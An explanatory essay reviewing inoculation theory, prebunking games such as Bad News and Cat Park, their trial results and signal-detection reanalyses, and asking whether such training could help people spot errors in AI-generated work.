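# Prebunking and inoculation games as a model for training people to spot AI errors

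## What is inoculation against misinformation, and why consider it for checking AI work?

Psychological inoculation prepares people for misleading material before they encounter it. A trainer warns them that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example and explains what is wrong with it. Social psychologists developed the method around 1960 to protect beliefs against persuasion, and researchers have since built it into games and short videos that teach the public to recognise misinformation. It might also help people with the newer task of checking an AI system's work.

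That job often falls to someone who does not know the subject. According to *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), as AI agents take on more of a task, the person's role moves from doing the work to steering it, which includes checking the results. The paper cites an analysis of workplace ChatGPT use in which 16.8% of the use was for work outside the person's own occupation. It also discusses "workslop", AI-generated work that looks complete but is of low quality. A reviewer (here, anyone who checks AI-produced work before others rely on it) cannot assume that work was done carefully because it looks finished.

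Experts can miss many AI errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI judge that scores teaching videos, then asked experts to verify that output. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors (their hit rate) and objected to 10% of the correct outputs (their false alarm rate). These rates would differ for other subjects and other errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that mistakes in AI-generated research may become harder for people to spot, while the volume of such research pushes reviewers to work faster.

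No course can teach a reviewer every subject, but one could perhaps teach AI failure types, the recurring ways in which AI output goes wrong, such as an invented source or an overstated result. Researchers have already proposed AI literacy of roughly this kind, but *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) points out that evaluating AI output is mentally demanding and that researchers know little about how everyday users do it. Misinformation researchers have worked on a similar teaching problem for much longer. Their results give a reason to try their method on AI errors but cannot show that it works there, because they concern essays, posts and headlines that people wrote to mislead.

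### A vaccine for beliefs

The theory comes from William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, started from the idea that people defend their beliefs mainly by avoiding the other side. A belief that has never met an objection is like a person raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but has no defences. The remedy works like a vaccine, exposing people to a harmlessly weak version of the opposing case that is still strong enough to provoke a defence.

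*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps in a typical inoculation treatment. The first is threat, the realisation that one's belief is open to attack, which motivates people to defend it. An explicit forewarning can produce threat, and so can simply seeing an unexpected counterargument. The second step is refutation in advance, in which the message raises some weak counterarguments and rebuts them, giving people material for their defence. More threat does not simply add resistance. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (Compton and van der Linden, 2026) suggests treating threat as a threshold that the treatment must reach to trigger the defence. It also describes threat as a feature that separates inoculation from literacy training. By that standard, a plain lesson on how AI systems fail would be literacy training unless it also made reviewers feel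 that they themselves could be fooled.

McGuire's 1961 experiment used 168 psychology students and four health beliefs that students accepted as truisms, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. The students thought they were taking a test of analytic thinking. They had five minutes to read each message of about 600 words and underline the crucial clause in every paragraph. A supportive message gave two reasons for the belief, for instance that routine check-ups catch illness early. A refutational message named two objections, for instance that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and rebutted them in detail. An attack message argued against the belief in an authoritative tone. At the end, the students rated their agreement with each belief on a 15-point scale.

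| What the students read | Mean belief (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the belief | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supportive arguments, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack using the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack using new objections | 9.96 |
| Supportive arguments and refuted objections, then an attack using new objections | 11.25 |

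The attack alone lowered belief by 2.50 points. Supportive arguments prevented 0.60 points of that drop, while refuting objections beforehand prevented 2.22 points, or nearly nine tenths, when the attack repeated those objections. Before any attack, however, belief was higher after supportive arguments (13.48) than after refuted objections (11.30), so judging the two lessons by how firmly students believed straight afterwards would have favored the less protective one.

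The row for new objections is a problem for anyone who hopes to train reviewers on general patterns, because protection vanished when the attack used arguments that the students had not seen refuted. Adding supportive arguments restored about half of it. McGuire suspected that the students had needed more time, because the attack came in the same session and people who have just discovered that a belief is vulnerable must still find support for it. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978) reviews an experiment that provides some evidence for this, in which McGuire left a week between defence and attack. The attack alone lowered belief from 13.23 to 5.73. Students who had read refutations of different objections ended at 8.70, which was not significantly worse than the result for students who had read refutations of the objections used in the attack. The founding experiments therefore gave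 conflicting results about how far protection extends to new objections.

The central comparison has held up better. In the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire ran with Papageorgis, belief stood at 12.62 without an attack and 6.64 after one. By Vinson's account, it stood at 7.39 when people saw supportive arguments before the attack and a little above 10 when they saw refuted objections instead. Fransen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 679 students from Dutch universities, using one truism about antibiotics and one about investing in education, and sent the attack two to seven days after the treatment. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supportive arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. On antibiotics alone, though, inoculation did not reliably beat no treatment. The team also had trouble finding truisms, because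 in a pilot test none of McGuire's originals still reached the required agreement of 13 out of 15.

### Prebunking, debunking and the kinds of inoculation

Debunking corrects a false claim after people have seen it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, concludes that debunking reduces false beliefs without eliminating them. People are still influenced by a claim after reading the correction, and fact-checkers must address claims one at a time while new ones spread faster. Prebunking prepares people beforehand, and inoculation is its most common form. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* notes that writers also use "prebunking" loosely for simple warnings and labels. A banner reminding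 users that AI can make mistakes would be prebunking in that loose sense, but not inoculation, because it contains no weakened example and no explanation of how to refute one.

Reviewers can seldom rely on debunking, because the work has just arrived and nobody has published a correction. *Citizens Versus the Internet* recommends inoculation for situations like this, where fact-checking is costly or unavailable.

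Inoculation can aim at a single claim or at a method. Issue-based inoculation prepares people for one particular false claim or argument. Technique-based inoculation prepares them for a way of misleading, such as emotional manipulation, that can turn up on any topic. Either kind can be passive, where a text or video hands people the refutation, or active, where people produce counterarguments themselves, often in a game or quiz. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested three of these combinations:

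- a text about one misleading claim, that scientists disagree about the human causes of global warming (issue-based and passive);
- *Bad News*, a game in which players spread invented misinformation on a simulated social network (technique-based and active);
- a short video about the misleading use of emotional language (technique-based and passive).

Few studies compare active and passive forms directly, as van der Linden and colleagues observe, so it is too early to assume that a game teaches better than a text.

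The case for teaching techniques is mainly about scale. There are too many false claims to address one by one, and they are often hard to predict, but the tricks behind them recur. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) point out in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* that a trainer can teach a trick without knowing which misleading content people will later see. The same reasoning makes the approach attractive for checking AI work. A reviewer who has learned that AI systems invent sources can look up the citations in a legal memo or a history essay without knowing much about either subject.

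### From protecting a belief to spotting a fault

McGuire's students succeeded by not changing their minds. A student who ignored every argument, good or bad, would have earned a perfect score, whether or not yearly check-ups were sound advice. Reviewers, however, have no settled belief about a new report, and they have to flag it if it is faulty and pass it if it is sound.

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports an experiment that falls between the two aims. Some of its 392 American participants read about an old cigarette advertisement that boasted the approval of 20,679 physicians. The text explained the trick of using "fake experts", people who seem qualified but are not, and mentioned that similar tactics occur in the climate debate. It did not name the petition that came next, in which more than 31,000 signatories with science degrees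 reject human-caused global warming. Participants then estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. The average estimate was 54.5% among people who read neither text, 44.5% after the petition alone and 51.6% when the tobacco lesson came first. Those averages did not differ reliably. The firmer finding was that the petition mainly swayed strong supporters of free markets, and the lesson removed this effect. Cook and colleagues taught a technique on one topic and tested it on another, but they still measured a belief about the climate.

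Later studies also changed the measure, asking people to judge the items themselves. Fransen and colleagues object that this is no longer McGuire's process. His treatment strengthens a belief people already hold about a topic, whereas lessons about manipulation help people notice that a message is manipulative, and people can notice this and still be influenced. This is a good objection to citing the truism experiments as proof that modern games work. It matters less for training reviewers, because noticing faults is most of a reviewer's job, but it does mean that the case for such training has to rest on studies of detection, which are much newer than the theory.

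### How researchers measure detection

The usual test is an item rating task, in which people rate a series of posts or headlines, some misleading and some sound, for reliability or manipulativeness. Roozenbeek and colleagues showed participants either a 90-second inoculation video or a neutral video, and then ten invented social media posts. Each post appeared at random in one of two versions, one that used a manipulation technique and one of similar content and length that didn't. One video dealt with false dichotomies, which present two options as if no others existed. For example, a headline might present a country as having to choose between improving its schools and dealing with street crime.

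The sound versions matter as much as the manipulative ones, because someone who calls every post manipulative will catch all the bad ones but also reject the sound ones. Researchers therefore look at discernment, the ability to tell the two apart.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert results into an effect size called d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average). In the Dutch replication, untreated students lost 2.22 points of belief and inoculated students lost 1.40, a difference of 0.82. The standard deviation across the two groups was about 2 points, so d is 0.82 divided by 2, or 0.41. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average inoculated student resisted the attack better than about 66% of untreated students.

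In the first five video experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues, which had 5,416 participants in total, the videos helped people tell posts that used the technique they had just been taught from posts that did not. Effect sizes (d) ranged from 0.28 for scapegoating to 0.68 for false dichotomies. The gains in discernment were smaller, from 0.10 to 0.32, when the same people rated how trustworthy the posts were, a task closer to a reviewer's decision.

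## What do the games teach, and how large is the effect straight afterwards?

*Bad News*, the best-known inoculation game, trains people to recognise misinformation by having them produce it. The Dutch anti-disinformation organisation DROG wrote the game with University of Cambridge researchers and released the English version in February 2018. It is free, runs in a web browser and takes about 15 minutes. Players start as anonymous social media users with something to complain about and finish as the owners of a fake news empire.

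### How Bad News works

Players see a short text or an image, such as a headline or a meme, and pick one of a few responses. DROG's *Information Sheet* (2018), a guide for teachers, explains that these choices change two scores, followers and credibility. Players do well when they choose as a real producer of disinformation would. They lose followers or credibility when they lie too blatantly, pick something ridiculous or behave too much like a good journalist. The aim is to gather as many followers as possible, and the game ends if credibility falls to zero.

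There are six levels, each with its own technique and a badge for completing it:

- Impersonation: players post from an account that resembles an official one, for example a false warning from the US Geological Survey about an earthquake near London. They then set up a news site with a professional-sounding name.
- Emotion: players publish a meme or an article about climate change or genetically modified organisms that makes readers angry or afraid. Choosing to discuss the science gets a negative response.
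- Polarisation: players take a real local story, such as a chemical spill, and blow it up to drive left and right apart. They also buy 4,000 automated Twitter accounts to spread it.
- Conspiracy: players persuade their followers that a secret group is behind some event or policy.
- Discredit: a fact-checker debunks the conspiracy theory, and players deny everything or attack the fact-checker. Apologising costs points.
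- Trolling: players combine the earlier techniques to turn a plane crash into a scandal, for instance by faking evidence of a cover-up, until the head of the investigating committee resigns.

Players have less freedom than the menus appear to give them. In the Discredit level, apologising, doing nothing and taking revenge all lead to the same next decision. Anyone who repeatedly refuses to buy the automated accounts cannot finish the game. The Daily Dot quotes the message that appears when a player tries to publish real news: "It's often better to blow an existing story way out of proportion." These limits have a teaching purpose, since everyone who completes the game has practised all six techniques.

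### One level, step by step

The Conspiracy level shows how this is supposed to work as inoculation. Players first invent a theory and post it on their news site, but every option is absurd, such as the claim that schools have stopped teaching cursive so that people will stop reading the *Communist Manifesto*. Followers object that the theory is too strange to believe. To regain credibility, players then choose a more plausible one, either about Agenda 21 (a non-binding United Nations plan for sustainable development) or about the World Health Organization using vaccinations to indoctrinate people. They score by casting doubt on the official account and asking leading questions, which their followers like, and lose points if they get carried away. Players finish by writing a serious-looking article, and if they do well, they gain devoted readers who increasingly distrust the mainstream media.

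The weakened dose is the conspiracy theory that players spread. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Nygren (2020), in *Prebunking interventions based on "inoculation" theory can reduce susceptibility to misinformation*, define "weakened" as strong enough to get people's attention but not convincing enough to fool them. They aimed for this with invented examples, humor and heavy exaggeration. The cursive theory fits this definition well because it has the usual features of a conspiracy theory but hardly anyone will believe it. Agenda 21 and the vaccine story are stronger doses because both circulate in the real world. They are weakened mostly by the setting, in which players know they are making propaganda.

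The refutation is harder to find in the game. McGuire's students read an objection to their belief and then a detailed rebuttal of it. In DROG's account of the Conspiracy level, nobody explains what is wrong with the Agenda 21 theory, and when a fact-checker does so in the next level, the player's task is to fight back. Players instead learn why the trick works, by seeing the same followers who rejected a wild claim accept a string of suggestive questions, although the player had no evidence either time. This undermines the technique without rebutting the particular claim, and players have to draw part of the lesson themselves.

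The forewarning is indirect too. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, write that setting up a fake news site in the game is meant to reveal how vulnerable people are to manipulation. In the first few minutes, players see two Twitter users fall for their impersonation, but they may not conclude that they could be fooled too. Henderson and Pallett, in *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, reviewed 22 such games and found that their designers often discuss the inoculation components only superficially. Anyone adapting the format to another subject would therefore have little guidance on which parts make it effective.

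### Other games, and the short videos

*Harmony Square* (2020) is the game most similar to *Bad News*. *Breaking Harmony Square* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) describes it as a ten-minute game about political misinformation in which the player, as Chief Disinformation Officer, sets the residents of a peaceful neighbourhood against each other. Its four levels cover five techniques: trolling, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories and artificial amplification, which means using bots and fake likes to make a message look popular. The player is also the villain in *Go Viral!*, which deals with health misinformation. The Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Bad News Game* page lists the UK Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the United Nations as partners on that game.

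In *Cranky Uncle*, a quiz about climate misinformation, people play as themselves rather than as a villain. In *Cat Park*, which teaches the same five techniques as *Harmony Square*, players turn a town against a plan to build a park for cats. Much of the game involves images. Players doctor pictures to support a conspiracy theory, assemble memes, and in one mini-game look for signs that someone has altered a photograph, such as duplicated elements. The campaign ends with the violent destruction of the park. Players then switch sides and try to repair the damage with fact-checks and other measures.

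Playing the villain is therefore a design choice and not part of the definition of inoculation. In Henderson and Pallett's list of 25 games and editions, nine give the player a bad role, eight a good one and one both, and the other seven involve little or no role-play. This matters for subjects such as AI errors, where there may be no villain to play.

Short videos leave out the role-play and the choices. The 90-second videos that Roozenbeek and colleagues tested each deal with one technique, which leaves time for a warning, an explanation and an example or two. A video on false dichotomies, for instance, can show somebody insisting that there are only two options and then point out others. Viewers are given the refutation, whereas *Bad News* players must work out much of it from how their followers react. The drawback is that covering six techniques would take six videos.

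### The first trials

Roozenbeek and van der Linden published the first large evaluation of *Bad News* in 2019. About 15,000 people who had found the game online rated the reliability of several Twitter posts before and after playing. According to Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, the misleading posts lost credibility with an average effect size of d = 0.52. For individual techniques, d ranged from 0.16 to 0.36. (Averaging over several posts evens out random variation, so the overall figure can exceed each of its parts.)

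Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Nygren then ran similar surveys inside translated versions of the game. In Germany, 2,038 players rated the reliability of six misleading posts on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating fell from 2.59 to 2.13 (d = 0.41). The effect was slightly smaller in Greece (d = 0.36) and Poland (d = 0.33). These players were already sceptical, since 4 is the neutral point of the scale. On average, the game made them more certain that the posts were unreliable, which is a smaller achievement than changing their minds. Some players may have believed a post before the game and stopped believing it afterwards, but many would have made the same practical decision both times.

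None of these studies had a control group, so they cannot show how much of the change was due to the game. People might rate a post lower the second time they see it even if they hadn't played the game. Players had also chosen to play a game about fake news and answer questions about it, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

Basol and colleagues dealt with the first problem by randomly assigning 196 people to play either *Bad News* or *Tetris* for 15 minutes. Everyone rated 18 invented misleading posts before and after playing, three for each technique. One was "New study shows that right-wing people lie more often than left-wing people". Roozenbeek and van der Linden used the same design for *Harmony Square*, with eight misleading posts that had circulated online and eight invented ones. The developers of *Cat Park* reused those 16 posts in a trial with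 380 participants.

| Game and type of post | Participants | Change after the game (points) | Change after *Tetris* (points) | Difference (points) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, invented posts | 196 | −0.45 | −0.09 | −0.36 | 0.60 |
| *Harmony Square*, real posts | 681 | −0.52 | −0.16 | −0.36 | 0.51 |
| *Harmony Square*, invented posts | 681 | −0.44 | −0.10 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| *Cat Park*, real and invented posts | 380 | −0.65 | −0.11 | −0.54 | 0.95 |

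Control participants who played *Tetris* also rated the posts lower the second time, so not all of the drop comes from what the prebunking games teach. In the *Bad News* trial, the control group's drop was a fifth of the drop among *Bad News* players. For the real posts in the *Harmony Square* trial, it was nearly a third of the drop among *Harmony Square* players. Most of the effect remains after accounting for the control groups, and it appears in all three trials.

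The *Cat Park* result needs some caution. The trial had 199 people in each group, but the researchers excluded nobody from the *Tetris* group and 18 from the *Cat Park* group, because some of the 18 had not filled in the survey. If the people who dropped out were less attentive than the rest, the game will look somewhat better than it is. The people who made these games also ran all three trials.

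The games had less consistent effects on confidence. *Bad News* players became surer of their ratings than *Tetris* players did (d = 0.52), but the gain appeared only among players whose ratings of the misleading posts had improved. *Harmony Square* also raised confidence (d = 0.30). *Cat Park* had no reliable effect, perhaps because spending even 15 minutes with doctored photographs makes people less sure of themselves and cancels the boost.

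### What an effect size of 0.60 means in points

Basol and colleagues describe their d of 0.60 as medium to large, following a common guideline. The difference was 0.36 points on a seven-step rating scale, or about a third of one step. Such a small difference gives a d of 0.60 because d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of people's changes, which were quite similar, with a standard deviation of about 0.6.

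The size of d depends heavily on which standard deviation is used. People's ratings of the posts varied more than their changes in ratings did, with a standard deviation of 0.85. Dividing the same 0.36 points by 0.85 gives a d of only 0.42. This also explains why d was only 0.41 in the German results, even though players' ratings fell by 0.45 points, exactly as much as those of the *Bad News* group in the controlled trial. Comparing d values between studies can therefore mislead, so it helps to look at the points as well. For example, *Cat Park*'s d of 0.95 amounts to about half a point.

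### Why ratings of misleading posts are not enough

All the posts in these three controlled trials were misleading, so the trials cannot show whether players got better at telling misleading posts from sound ones or just became more suspicious of everything. Suppose two people rate misleading posts 3 and sound posts 5 on average before playing, and both rate misleading posts 2.5 afterwards. The first still rates sound posts 5, so the gap between the two kinds has grown from 2 points to 2.5, and this player has become better at telling them apart. The second now rates sound posts 4.5, so the gap is still 2 points and this player has only become more suspicious. A test with only misleading posts would record the same half-point improvement for both.

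Comparing players with a *Tetris* group shows that the game caused the change, but not whether the change was better judgement or general suspicion. A game about fake news can cause either just as easily, and *Tetris* causes neither. The *Cat Park* researchers acknowledged that their players might have come to see all information as less reliable. They had deliberately left out reliable posts, reasoning that the game is meant to teach people to spot manipulation techniques, not to separate good content from bad.

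That aim is defensible for a game about propaganda, but it would not suit reviewers of AI work. A trial of reviewer training would need to include sound work in its test from the beginning.

Some early *Bad News* surveys did include sound posts. In the Swedish one, ratings of three misleading posts fell (d = 0.24) while ratings of three sound posts stayed the same, which looks like better judgement. However, one of the sound posts said that Brexit would happen in 2019, and another said that Donald Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border. Most people who followed the news at the time already knew these things, so only extreme suspicion would have made them doubt the posts. Unfamiliar sound posts would have been a harder test, and the video experiments came closer to that by using matched pairs of posts.

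### What the pooled estimates add

Two recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate, cover this field. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pooled 42 inoculation studies with 42,530 participants. Huang, Jia and Yu (2024), in *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, pooled 49 experiments with 81,155 participants. They studied media literacy training in general, so their figures are not estimates for inoculation alone.

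| Outcome | Lu and colleagues (d) | Lu and colleagues, adjusted for missing studies (d) | Huang and colleagues (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less belief in misleading items | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| More belief in sound items | 0.20 | 0.04 | No headline figure |
| Better discernment | 0.20 | No adjustment needed | 0.76 |

The adjustment allows for publication bias, the tendency of studies with disappointing results to stay unpublished. Lu and colleagues used a standard method that estimates which results are missing and adds estimates of them. For misleading items, it added 14 hypothetical studies, which cut the effect by more than half and made it statistically non-significant. Such corrections are rough, especially when the studies differ as much as these do, but they are a reason to treat 0.36 as uncertain.

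Belief in sound items rose slightly on average after inoculation. It would have fallen if inoculation had made people suspicious of everything. The increase came from what Lu and colleagues call passive inoculation, which they defined as graphics and courses (d = 0.38). Belief in sound items did not change after active inoculation (d = −0.03), which covers videos and games, the formats that made inoculation famous.

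These estimates have more serious problems. In *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) concluded that at least 11 of the 31 studies behind the estimate for misleading items, carrying 35.7% of the weight, should not have been included. Eight had measured something other than how credible people found misinformation, and three had reported only scores that mixed different kinds of items. For sound items, at least 11 of the 26 studies, carrying 41.1% of the weight, had measured the wrong outcome. Loughnan and colleagues also found implausible sample sizes and objected to classifying inoculation as active or passive by its medium instead of by what participants do.

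Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*, clarified how they had selected and coded the studies but did not revise the estimates. Nobody has yet rerun the analysis without the disputed studies, and doing so could raise or lower the figure for sound items in particular.

The discernment estimate is the most relevant one for reviewers, but it rests on only 12 studies. Loughnan and colleagues criticised this estimate less than the others, mainly objecting that it should have included at least two more studies. It is also hard to reconcile with the other two estimates, probably because each draws on a different set of studies. If the same participants had lowered their ratings of misleading items by 0.36 and raised their ratings of sound ones by 0.20, their discernment should have improved by more than 0.20. Huang and colleagues' much larger figure of 0.76 should also be compared with caution,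 because it covers a wider range of training, some of it spread over several sessions. They found stronger effects with multiple sessions than with one, and among college students than among people recruited through online work platforms.

In Lu and colleagues' data, studies that tested people both before and after the training found a larger drop in belief in misleading items than studies that tested them only afterwards (d = 0.53 against 0.21), but a smaller improvement in discernment (d = 0.09 against 0.26). These were different studies of different interventions, and the disputed ones may be among them, so the design may not be the cause. Still, the pattern suggests that the big drops in the *Bad News* and *Cat Park* trials may not mean equally big gains in judgement. Reanalyses of the raw data have reached opposite conclusions. One that Leder and colleagues cite suggests that some of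 the games may not improve discernment at all, but *Helping people spot misinformation*, by Stafford, describes a later reanalysis of 33 studies which found that inoculation does improve it.

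## Do players judge better, or only distrust more?

The reanalyses that disagree about inoculation games all use signal detection theory, which separates how well people judge from how suspicious they are. According to Stafford, the theory grew out of studies of Second World War radar operators, who had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or static. A simple count of correct answers combines judgment and suspicion. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out that someone who believes everything can get the same quiz score as someone who believes nothing. Their scores are equal when half the statements are true.

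### Separating judgement from suspicion

The theory assumes that every item gives a person some impression of how faulty it is. Faulty items seem worse on average, but some sound items look dubious and some faulty ones look fine. The person sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and flags every item that seems worse than that. Discernment depends on how well these impressions separate faulty items from sound ones, and response bias depends on where the person sets the cut-off. People can move the cut-off without getting any better at telling the two kinds apart.

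Researchers calculate both from the hit rate (the share of faulty items that a person flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound items that the person flags):

*d′* = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

*c* = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The measure *d′* ("d prime"), which is different from the effect size d, is the distance between the two kinds of item. It is zero for someone who is guessing. The measure *c* is the position of the cut-off. It is zero when someone misses faulty items as often as they flag sound ones, positive when they are reluctant to flag, and negative when they flag too readily.

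Suppose a reviewer takes a course on AI errors. Beforehand, the reviewer flags 60% of faulty reports and 10% of sound ones. Afterwards, the figures are 75% and 19.5%.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60% | 75% |
| False alarms | 10% | 19.5% |
| z(hits) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| z(false alarms) | −1.28 | −0.86 |
| *d′* (discernment) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| *c* (response bias) | 0.51 | 0.09 |

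The reviewer catches more errors because the cut-off is lower, but is no better at telling faulty reports from sound ones. Simpler measures would have shown an improvement. The gap between hits and false alarms grew from 50 points to 55.5, and on a test with equal numbers of faulty and sound reports, the share of correct answers would have risen from 75% to almost 78%. Lowering the cut-off added more hits than false alarms because it started near the middle of the bell curve for faulty reports, where many reports lie, and far out on the curve for sound ones, where fewer do.

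The same arithmetic applies to the experts in *EduPanel*, who had a hit rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Treated as a single reviewer, they had a *d′* of about 1.13 and a *c* of about 0.72, so they were reluctant to flag. A course that lowered *c* to zero and changed nothing else would raise their hit rate to 71%, but it would also raise their false alarm rate to 29%. The course would look very successful if only the errors caught were reported.

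These two measures leave out myside bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's views and reject information that does not. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) distinguish it as a third influence in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*. Someone with this bias may trust some items too much and others too little, and these errors can cancel out in an overall figure for *c*.

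### What an ROC curve shows

Most inoculation studies have participants rate each item's reliability from 1 to 7, so there is no single cut-off between flagging an item and passing it. Researchers can instead try every cut-off in turn. They first count only a rating of 1 as a flag and calculate the hit rate and false alarm rate. Then they count ratings of 1 or 2 as flags, which raises both rates, and so on up the scale. Plotting the hit rate (vertical axis) against the false alarm rate (horizontal axis) for each cut-off produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

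Guessing produces a straight diagonal line, because hits and false alarms rise at the same rate. Better discernment bows the curve towards the top left corner, where a person would catch every faulty item and never flag a sound one. A change in response bias moves a person to another point without changing the curve itself, as with the reviewer's results before and after the course.

The area under the curve sums up discernment in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. It equals the chance that a person will rate a randomly chosen faulty item as less reliable than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. For the reviewer in the example, it is about 0.86. Unlike *d′*, the area does not require impressions of sound and faulty items to follow bell curves of the same width.

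### The challenge to the games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) were the first to apply this method widely to inoculation games. They reanalysed the raw data from five published papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. They treated true news as the signal, so in their paper a hit means believing a true item and a false alarm means believing a fake one. Here, a hit means flagging a faulty item. This reversal doesn't change discernment, but it flips the sign of the bias. When they write that players responded more "conservatively", they mean that players called more items false.

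Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's findings cast doubt on Basol and colleagues' trial of *Bad News* against *Tetris*. Participants had also rated three true posts, which the published results left out. With those included, the area under the curve, a measure of how well people tell true posts from false ones, rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among *Bad News* players and from 0.70 to 0.71 among *Tetris* players. Neither change was statistically significant. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured response bias on an index from −1 to 1, on which higher values here mean more suspicion. It rose from 0.07 to 0.24 among *Bad News* players, but only from 0.03 to 0.07 among *Tetris* players. Three true posts provide only weak evidence about discernment, but the results give no sign that the game improved it.

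In a survey of 1,771 *Go Viral!* players, ratings fell for both misleading and true posts, but more for the misleading ones. The game's developers took this as evidence of improved discernment, but a change in suspicion alone can produce the same pattern, as the reviewer example shows. The area under the curve rose only from 0.89 to 0.90. In a controlled trial of the same game, discernment did not change straight after play. It was better a week later, but *Tetris* players had improved too, apparently because the follow-up test used posts that were easier to judge.

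Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then pooled all the results. These were eight sets of data from people who played a prebunking game and five from control groups, who played *Tetris* or no game, although the paper describes them as 13 experiments.

| Change from before to after (d) | Prebunking game | Control | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 | .606 |
| Tendency to call items false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 | .012 |

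The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the games had no effect. For response bias, that probability is about 1 in 80, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For discernment, it is more than 1 in 2.

The pooled data cannot distinguish a game that has no effect on discernment from one with a small benefit, although the paper's title says that the games do not improve it. The p-value is .606, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, of about −0.2 to 0.4. That range includes both zero and 0.20, the average gain in discernment that Lu and colleagues found in their meta-analysis. Some of the separate results do give evidence against an improvement. In the *Bad News* group of the *Tetris* trial, for instance, the data were about six times as likely if discernment had stayed the same as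 if it had changed. The size of the shift in suspicion is also uncertain, with an interval of about 0.1 to 0.7.

### Why the choice of sound items matters

*Bad News* players did get better at telling true items from misleading ones in one large data set. Among 13,564 people in the original online survey, the area under the curve, which measures this ability, rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the rise to the items, because the two true ones were obviously reliable and the three misleading ones were ambiguous.

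Their argument also applies to the Swedish survey, whose sound posts were too familiar to doubt. People rarely change their minds about something they are certain of, so if only the misleading posts are open to doubt, a game that just makes players more suspicious will lower the ratings of those posts alone. The gap between the ratings of sound and misleading posts will widen and the ROC curve will bow further outwards, as if the players had become better judges. ROC analysis cannot correct for this imbalance in the items. Conversely, pairing obviously false posts with ambiguous true ones would make a useful game look harmful. A fair test needs sound and faulty items that seem about equally plausible before the training.

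*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence against one part of this argument, that suspicion mainly affects ambiguous posts. The researchers sorted posts by how true each participant had thought them before playing. The posts that lost the most credibility were those participants had initially believed, including true ones. Posts with high ratings had further to fall on the scale, which may partly explain this pattern, but the game still made players less likely to believe true posts they had previously believed.

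### Evidence from other researchers

Graham and colleagues also ran the most direct independent test of *Bad News*. Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated the *Tetris* comparison with their own selection of tweets, rewritten for Canadians. Each set had 24 false tweets and eight true ones. In total, 353 people took part.

All four teams found that the game lowered belief in false tweets, as the original trial had. Across the teams, belief fell by d = 0.58 for false tweets and by almost as much, d = 0.51, for true ones. Players did not get better at telling true tweets from false ones, as measured by the area under the curve, and the data were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on this measure as if it had one. One team found a slightly larger effect on false tweets than on true ones (p = .04), but this difference did not hold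 in the combined data.

The replications have weaknesses. Graham and colleagues calculated that if the game had lowered belief only in false tweets, they would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference between true and false tweets in average ratings. Three quarters of the tweets were false, which may have taught people to expect falsehoods, and even the *Tetris* players became a little more suspicious. The true tweets may also have looked more like misinformation than true tweets usually do. These weaknesses don't account for the main result, because the *Tetris* players saw the same tweets and their belief in the true ones did not drop significantly.

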